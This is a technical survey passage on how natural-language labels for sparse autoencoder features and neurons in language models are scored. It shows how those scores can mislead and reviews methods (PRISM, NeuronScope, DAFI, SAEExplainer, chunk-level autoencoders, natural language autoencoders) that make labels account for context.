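| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Drawing different passages from the same collection was enough to make simulation scores almost useless for ranking features. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Low overlap can also mean that the features barely differ in quality, but either way the scores don't reliably identify the best ones.

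If a feature's label scores 0.9 on news and 0.6 on forum posts, the gap may be due to sampling rather than context, because two samples of news might have differed just as much. A researcher should therefore score several samples from each context and check that scores differ more between contexts than between samples from the same context.

van der Ben and colleagues point out that disagreement between collections can be real, because some features are specialized. But rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general text, so specialization can't easily explain the disagreement. They recommend that researchers repeat the random draw and treat scores with an intraclass correlation below 0.5 with caution.

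### Scores that need no explanation

It should be hard to get a good score without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried to score well using simple rules that ignore both the label and the words of the passage. The scoring failed most clearly on fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 small features. The code that built those tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones, so the number of marked tokens gave a clue to which passages were active.

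One rule was given the number of marks in the inactive passages and accepted every passage with a different number. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. A version that wasn't given the number in advance scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The language models' answers didn't follow the number of marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage matching marks, the counting rule fell to 0.499, while the score of the one model retested hardly changed. But a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule with no access to the label does better on the original passages.

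Simulation has a similar weakness. In most of the passages Neuronpedia stores for these features, the strongest activation is on the middle token of 17. Always predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the others gave an average correlation of 0.73. Cutting the passages at random positions removed this clue.

The most direct way to check whether a scoring model uses the labels is to shuffle them. On the newly cut passages, a commercial scoring model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.33 when given the correct labels and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B had 0.19 and 0.02. Both models were therefore using the labels, even though their scores look much worse than the 0.73 from guessing the middle token.

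Chen also shows how to separate a simulation score into the part that comes from choosing the right tokens and the part that comes from choosing the right passages:

$$r=\rho_{\text{tokens}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}+\rho_{\text{passages}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{tokens}}$ is the correlation between the real and predicted values within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $\rho_{\text{passages}}$ is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages. $B$ is the share of the real variance that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A label like "the word 'the'" could have a high $\rho_{\text{tokens}}$ but a low $\rho_{\text{passages}}$, which would suggest that it leaves out a condition on the context.

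For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a predictor given only each passage's average activation would have scored 0.29, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.16. The predictor had an advantage because GPT-4 wasn't given those averages, but its score shows how much of a simulation score can come from identifying the passages where a neuron is more active.

Other baselines replace the unit instead of the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that labels scored similarly for trained models and models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with random components had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

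If shuffled labels score as well as the real ones, the score is not evidence that the labels are accurate. A high score is also not evidence that training gave a unit a meaningful role if features of a random model score well too. The labels for those random features may still be accurate, since even a random network can contain a unit that responds to the word "the".

Chen shows that the level of a score can be misleading, not that published rankings of dictionaries or features are wrong. Other measures of dictionary quality have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits the widely used SAEBench suite and concludes that researchers should stop using two of its metrics.

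### Weak activations, effects and length

Labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly often fail on passages that activate it weakly, so researchers could score a label separately on several ranges of activation. How much the weak range matters depends on what the label is used for. A feature with a value of 1 adds a tenth as much to the residual stream as the same feature with a value of 10, so weak activations may matter little to the output. But a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active would raise it at either value.

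Input and output scores should also stay separate. A label that scores 0.9 for describing what activates a feature and 0.1 for describing what the feature does averages 0.5, the same as a label that scores 0.5 on both. Someone searching for text would want the first label, but someone steering the model would want neither. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes testing whether features are causally necessary by running ablations one after another until the evidence is strong enough. The method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass, but it doesn't test whether a feature's label explains why the feature matters.

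Length is harder to deal with. A label that listed the test passages would be right about all of them. Testing on new passages removes that advantage, but a long label can still score well by covering many unrelated things. One remedy is to subtract a small amount from the score for every word. With a penalty of 0.001 per word, a 50-word label that scores 0.90 drops to 0.85, just below a 10-word label that drops from 0.87 to 0.86.

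There is no obvious way to choose the size of a length penalty, and a penalty works against labels that state their conditions. "Birds" is shorter than "birds, but only in flight", so with a large enough penalty it would score higher even for a feature that never activates on birds on the ground. Reporting length next to the score, or comparing labels of similar length, avoids having to choose a penalty. Scores designed for several descriptions of one unit need to be considered separately.

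### Trying to prove a label wrong

A researcher can also search for counterexamples instead of waiting for a sample to include one. *SAGE* (2025) uses a language model that proposes a label, writes texts to test it, and revises it. One Qwen3 4B feature had a published label about negative contractions with "n't". In tests, the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", and the revised label covers only "can't".

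*SAEExplainer* (2026) also tests labels by having a model write new text from them. One feature's published label described web development instructions, but text written from it did not activate the feature. Text written from a more specific label, about the Dart programming language, activated the feature strongly.

Tests that use text generated from a label are good at showing when the label is too broad, but they can't show when it is too narrow. If a feature labeled "Dart" responded to all programming languages, text about Dart would still activate it every time. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that scores based only on generated text favor overly specific labels for this reason. The researcher also needs to check which existing texts activate the feature and whether the label covers them, as Huang and colleagues did.

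Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that supposedly represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. This noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

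That range includes small effects. Across the 14 combinations in the main results, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of features. The classification also used whichever way of inserting words worked best for each feature, which makes positive results more likely.

For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what activated each one and searched for two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the feature at more than half its highest value on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that activated it at less than 5% of that value. The search ran for up to ten rounds and found counterexamples for every feature. Many of the features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

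This is good evidence that a difference in activation between two collections doesn't justify the label "reasoning", but weaker evidence that none of the features has anything to do with reasoning. Features with ordinary content labels missed 7% to 15% of English paraphrases in the Serbian study, so a determined search would probably find counterexamples for many features with useful labels. The same model also proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment. Running the search on features whose labels researchers already trust would show how many of those labels it also rejects.

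The results also don't show that the features change meaning with context. A feature that responds to "Let's break down" in both a math solution and a recipe may simply be mislabeled. Counterexamples are most useful when the researcher uses them to write a better label and then tests it on new text.

### When one simple score is enough

All these checks cost time and money, and a dictionary can hold millions of features. The paper that introduced detection and fuzzing argues that a label should mainly tell people when a feature is active. Each feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so most of its variation is between active and inactive. Researchers can use a cheap score on every feature to filter out the worst labels, and save the expensive tests for the labels that matter.

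Averages over many features are also far more stable than scores for single ones. In Pythia 160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. Choosing a single score in advance also prevents researchers from running many tests and reporting only the best result.

A low score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the unit is hard to interpret, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual procedure makes it hard to tell which. If the unit's meaning depends on context, the score can also be low because the label fits most text but is wrong for the rest.

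How much testing a label needs therefore depends on its use. A bad label wastes only a few minutes for someone searching Neuronpedia for features to study, so one detection score is probably enough. A developer who uses a feature to monitor a chat model for medical advice needs to know how well the label works in medical conversations, even if they make up only 5% of the traffic.

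## Explanations that allow for context

If a label works in some contexts and fails in others, the simplest fix is to add the missing condition, for example by changing "birds" to "birds in flight". But someone has to find the condition, and one condition may not be enough. Researchers have therefore tried writing several labels for each unit, searching for conditions by experiment, choosing different units, and describing each activation separately.

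### Several labels for one unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method, PRISM, that writes five labels for every unit:

1. Run the model on excerpts of web text, each 512 tokens long, and record the unit's average activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
3. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a separate embedding model, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
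4. Show the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a label.

OpenAI had listed one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. Some of these labels may overlap, since "a mile" states a quantity just as "one mile" does.

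The clusters reflect what the excerpts are about, which may not be why the unit is active. A neuron that responded to commas could be active in recipes, contracts and match reports, which PRISM would probably put in different clusters. The marked tokens should help Gemini identify the commas, but the method produces five clusters whether or not the unit has five behaviors.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the five labels, so a low score suggests that the unit has several unrelated meanings. In Llama 3.1 8B, labels for the same neuron were often hardly more alike than labels from different neurons. Those neurons may have many meanings, or the labels may mostly describe the topics of the clusters. Hand ratings by one of the researchers largely agreed with the score, but they covered only six units and used the same clusters.

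For the description score, Gemini writes ten texts that fit a label. The researchers compare the unit's average activation on each of these with its average activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. If $g_j$ is the value on generated text $j$ and $c_i$ is the value on unrelated text $i$, the score is the share of pairs in which the generated text has the higher value:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[c_i<g_j]$$

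A useless label should score about 0.5. The table gives averages over about 60 units per row:

| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For sparse autoencoder features, even the best of the five labels was no better than a single label. This may be partly due to the averaging, because a feature active on three of 512 tokens barely changes the text's average.

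*NeuronScope* lets the number of labels vary. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits these explanations into sentences with one condition each. The method clusters the sentences by similarity and keeps one from each cluster. It then revises each remaining sentence for up to five rounds. In every round, GPT-4o proposes eight new versions, another model predicts the neuron's activations from each, and the method keeps the version that gives the most accurate predictions.

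Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B ended up with about five labels each, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B with two or three. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.62.

The resulting labels don't always describe separate meanings. One neuron's three labels are about the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world, which includes the other two. For another neuron, the early explanations mention words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final labels does, and three of them overlap on code comments and the "#" symbol. Because the method clusters sentences from explanations instead of activations, the final list can omit a behavior that the neuron still has.

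### Whether longer lists only seem better

A list of labels has an unfair advantage over a single label if it is scored by its best label. Suppose worthless labels were equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. One such label would score 0.5 on average, but the best of five would average 0.83.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* measured this advantage in a control experiment in which each GPT-2 XL neuron was given five labels that belonged to other neurons. These labels scored 0.52 on average, but the best of each five averaged 0.65, about the same as a single label for the right neuron, which scored 0.64.

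The best of the five real labels scored 0.85, so PRISM's labels contain information about their neurons. But the five labels' average, 0.65, is no better than the single labels' average. A fairer comparison would give the older method five attempts too, each with a different sample of passages, and count its best label.

Taking the best score also ignores any false labels in the list. It would be better to treat the list as one claim, that the unit is active on a text if and only if the text fits at least one label. Suppose a unit is active on 100 test texts. Label A fits 40 of them, label B fits another 30, and neither fits any inactive text. Label C fits 70 inactive texts and no active ones.

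| List | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |
| A and B | 100% | 70% | 0.82 |
| A, B and C | 50% | 70% | 0.58 |

Adding B makes the list much better, but adding C cancels nearly all of the gain. A best-of-list score would not fall when C was added.

The main results in *NeuronScope* compare revised labels only with unrevised ones, so they are not evidence that several labels predict activations better than one. The revision step also chooses each label from up to 40 versions based on their scores. Because a version can score well by chance, the final scores need to come from passages that were not used to choose it.

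Even an accurate list can leave out when each label applies, and neither method provides this information. If a monitor shows a value of 5 for a neuron labeled "calculation, or code comments", a reader can't tell which of the two caused it without looking at the text. A list that included the contexts, such as "calculation in prose, comments in code", would give researchers a prediction to test in each one.

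### Searching for the condition by experiment

A label may need to state a condition that never appears in the sampled passages. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that runs its own experiments on a feature. It describes what activates the feature, what amplifying the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It then tests these descriptions, decides what to try next, and revises them for up to ten rounds.

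One of its tools puts every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, into a short template. For a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, none of the 255,994 tokens activated it when they came first in the text. When the agent put "Despite" before each one, 39 of them activated it. The strongest activations came from "soundness" and "flawless", and "reassurance" also activated it.

A label such as "something good, after 'despite'" would include the condition. Adding a word also shifts the next token by one position, so a scan with a different first word would help to confirm that "Despite" itself matters. That shift alone is unlikely to explain why the tokens quoted in the study have such similar meanings. The feature might also respond after "although", which would make the condition too narrow.

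To score a description of what activates a feature, a language model writes texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first kind that do activate it and $B$ is the share of the second kind that don't, the score is

$$S=\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE*, an earlier agent that also revises its labels. In a set of 250 features, the share whose three descriptions all passed the study's tests rose from 8% before revision to 80% afterward. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the agent revises its descriptions against the same kinds of tests that produce the final scores.

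Another feature in layer 18 shows how a description can pass and still be incomplete. In Neuronpedia's 45 example passages, the feature peaks mostly on the English word "the". The vocabulary scan added tokens such as "inthe" and the Italian "nella", which means "in the". One resulting description covered only Italian words of this kind, yet it had a perfect score.

DAFI's descriptions also show how often a label for what activates a feature would mislead someone about its effects. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both, about 29% had the same concept in both descriptions. In 64%, the concepts differed but were clearly connected, as with a feature that is active on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7%, Liu and colleagues found no established connection, as with a feature that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".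 The exact shares are uncertain, because two researchers who classified a sample of 40 features agreed on only 70% of them.

*SAEExplainer* uses similar experiments to train the model that writes the labels. The researchers give this model only the feature's direction, which they add to the model's activations. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. In a second stage, it writes several candidate labels for each new feature. Another model writes texts from each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Training then makes high-scoring labels more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The researchers repeat the second stage once.

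In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the trained model's labels activated the right feature 46% of the time, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the improvements are added conditions. One label changed from "naval ships and their specifications" to shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly in the Royal Navy. None of the texts written from the first version activated the feature, and all of those written from the last version did.

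The reward has a weakness because it counts only the highest activation among a label's texts. If five texts from one label produce activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 12, that label beats another whose texts all produce 8. Like other scores based only on generated text, the reward also favors overly specific labels, so training can replace a label that is too broad with one that is too narrow. Also rewarding labels for how much of the existing activating text they cover would reduce this risk.

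### Changing the unit

Some labels may need so many conditions because the unit is a poor choice. If a feature responds to single tokens, a description of it has to account for the text around each one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead train sparse autoencoders on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The input is the average of the chunk's activations:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}h_t$$

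Averaging over a passage favors directions whose readings persist throughout it. Suppose one direction has a reading of 10 on each of eight commas in a 128-token chunk and 0 on every other token, while another, for legal text, has a reading of 2 on every token. The first reading is five times as large on the commas, but its average over the chunk is about 0.6, compared with 2 for the second.

In the simplest version, Mean-Chunk, the autoencoder reconstructs this average. In Cross-Chunk, it predicts the average for a neighboring chunk of the same document, which the language model has processed separately. Two passages about a volcano may share few words, so a feature for volcanic activity is more useful for this task than a feature for a particular phrase.

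The researchers trained these autoencoders on a layer of Qwen3.5 9B and compared them with ones trained on single tokens. A language model judged whether each of 1,000 randomly chosen features represented a high-level concept. A feature qualified if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning that no surface pattern could explain. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features represented high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% of those in a standard token-level dictionary.

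They also looked for features that detect backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They rewrote test passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the two token-level methods each detected less than 5%. When the cue words were present, one of the token-level methods detected the most reasoning passages overall. Chunk features therefore seem to help most when the wording is unfamiliar.

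A chunk feature can't show which word matters, and a chunk that changes subject halfway has one set of features for both subjects. The language model also never computes these averages, since its later layers receive a separate vector for each token. Chunk features may therefore be better for finding passages than for explaining how the model processes them. Amplifying a Mean-Chunk feature's direction moved the model's writing toward the labeled concept more effectively than amplifying token-level features, but this shows only that the direction can affect the output.

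Chunk features could also supply the conditions for labels of token features. If a feature labeled "the word 'the'" were active only in chunks that activate a "legal text" feature, a researcher could combine the two labels. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

The opposite approach is to split neurons into smaller units. Foote separated a neuron's behaviors by clustering the products of its inputs and weights. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of products to build new units. It collects the neuron's strongest activations, clusters them by which inputs contributed most, and creates one subunit for each cluster. If an input matters mainly to one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets the input's entire weight. Otherwise, several subunits share the weight.

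For instance, a neuron with input weights (2, 3, 1) could be split into two subunits with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5). On the input (1, 1, 2), the neuron's sum is 7 and the subunits' sums are 3 and 4. The subunits' weights always add up to the neuron's weights, so their sums add up to the neuron's sum before its nonlinear function. The split therefore does not change the model's behavior.

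The main results come from DINOv2, an image model, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The average score for similarity among the examples that activate a unit most strongly rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits. Single-concept labels also predicted activations better for the subunits, scoring 34.1 compared with 10.5 for the original neurons. The model's image classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas replacing its activations with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders usually lowered it.

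Splitting the weights at random would preserve the model's behavior just as well, so the evidence that the subunits are meaningful comes from the other two measures. Bağcı and colleagues also point out that subunit values can be negative and are rarely zero. Two subunits with values of 5 and −5 cancel out, so a label could describe a strongly active subunit while the neuron as a whole contributes nothing.

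### Describing one activation at a time

A more radical option is to give up labels for units and instead describe what an activation represents at one point in one text. The methods for doing this resemble those that translate a feature's direction into English, but they take the activation at that point as input instead of the feature's direction.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a label from a feature's direction alone, using directions paired with Neuronpedia labels that another language model judged reliable. In layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of a random sample of features that met the same standard but were left out of training. Agreement was much lower in late layers and in smaller models, falling to about 4% in layer 22 of the 1-billion-parameter model.

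This method gives a feature the same label whatever text it appears in, so it makes labels easier to produce but doesn't make them allow for context. Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels is also a limited test, because a model that learns to reproduce an overly broad label counts as correct.

Meng and colleagues cite related work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) on putting activations from particular contexts into words. Their natural language autoencoders work like sparse autoencoders, except that the code in the middle is English text. One language model, the writer, receives an activation $h$ and describes it. A second model, the reader, receives only the description $d$ and has to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

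$$\lVert h-\hat{h}(d)\rVert^2$$

No one has to supply correct descriptions, so the method doesn't repeat the errors in existing labels. Because $h$ already includes what attention has copied from earlier tokens, the method can describe "bank" differently in a fishing story than in a loan agreement.

The built-in test is how well the reader reproduces activations from new text. Since a model's activations tend to point in similar directions, the error should be compared with the error from always guessing the average activation. If $\bar{h}$ is that average, the share of variance explained is

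$$1-\frac{\sum\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A good result shows that the description contains information about the activation. It doesn't show that the description is true, and there are at least three ways for the two to come apart:

- The models could develop a private code. If the writer always put "a medieval castle" for French text and the reader learned what this stood for, the reconstruction would be accurate and the English would be false.
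- The writer could add details that the reader ignores. An activation might represent only a formal complaint, while the description mentions a lawyer in Boston. If "Boston" doesn't affect the reconstruction, the error gives the writer no reason to leave it out.
- The writer could work out what the text probably said and describe that. The description might then be accurate about the text but include things that the model makes no use of.

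Lin and Chanin warned of this kind of confabulation when they used such a translator to label features. Ordinary methods can also produce fluent but wrong labels. *SAEExplainer* describes a Llama 3.1 8B feature that GPT-5 had labelled as responding to verbs ending in "-s", as in "she signs". A sentence full of such verbs did not activate the feature at all, but a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates" did.

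Some of these errors are easy to check by comparing the explanation's claims about the text with the text itself. To find out whether a detail matters to the reconstruction, a researcher can replace "Boston" with "Chicago" in the explanation and see whether the reconstruction changes. Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, the researcher could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model's answer changes from one city to the other.

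### What a user gains and loses

The largest gain in accuracy should come from adding a condition where a unit really has one, and this can add little length. "Something good, after 'despite'" is only two words longer than "something good". Five separate labels take longer to read, and they make a unit's behavior harder to predict if a reader doesn't know which applies. A description of a single activation can be longer still, but it only has to cover one point in one text.

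Some methods take too much compute to use on large dictionaries. EleutherAI estimates that labeling 1.5 million features costs $1,300, or about a tenth of a cent per label. PRISM needs about nine minutes per unit on one high-end GPU, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take roughly 100 days. DAFI uses about 760,000 language model tokens per feature, or more than 12 billion for the same dictionary. PRISM and DAFI are practical for the few features in a monitor, but not for every feature in a model with dozens of layers.

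DAFI's vocabulary scans are also best suited to explaining a small number of features. For one feature, they ran about 0.6 million tokens through the model being studied, compared with 4.7 million for Neuronpedia's usual pass over a collection of text. For 100 features, the scans needed 8.8 million tokens, because each follow-up scan covered only one feature, while the usual pass covers them all.

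Once trained, a translator such as SAEVerbalizer needs only one short prompt per feature. A natural language autoencoder also uses little compute per description, but there is no limit to the number of activations someone might want described. At 50 words per token, describing one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation would produce 50,000 words.

The ability to generalize is harder to replace. A developer can use a unit's label to predict what will happen in texts that nobody has looked at yet, and so to decide which feature to monitor. A description of one activation may help an investigator understand why a model gave a particular answer, but not predict whether the same thing would happen in the next conversation.

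A researcher could generalize from such descriptions by collecting many from contexts where one feature was active and looking for what they share. The result would still be a label for the feature and would need testing in new contexts like any other. But the researcher would know which contexts the descriptions came from, and could group them by kind of text before looking for a common meaning. If the descriptions from news reports had nothing in common with those from novels, the researcher would have reason to write a separate label for each kind of text.
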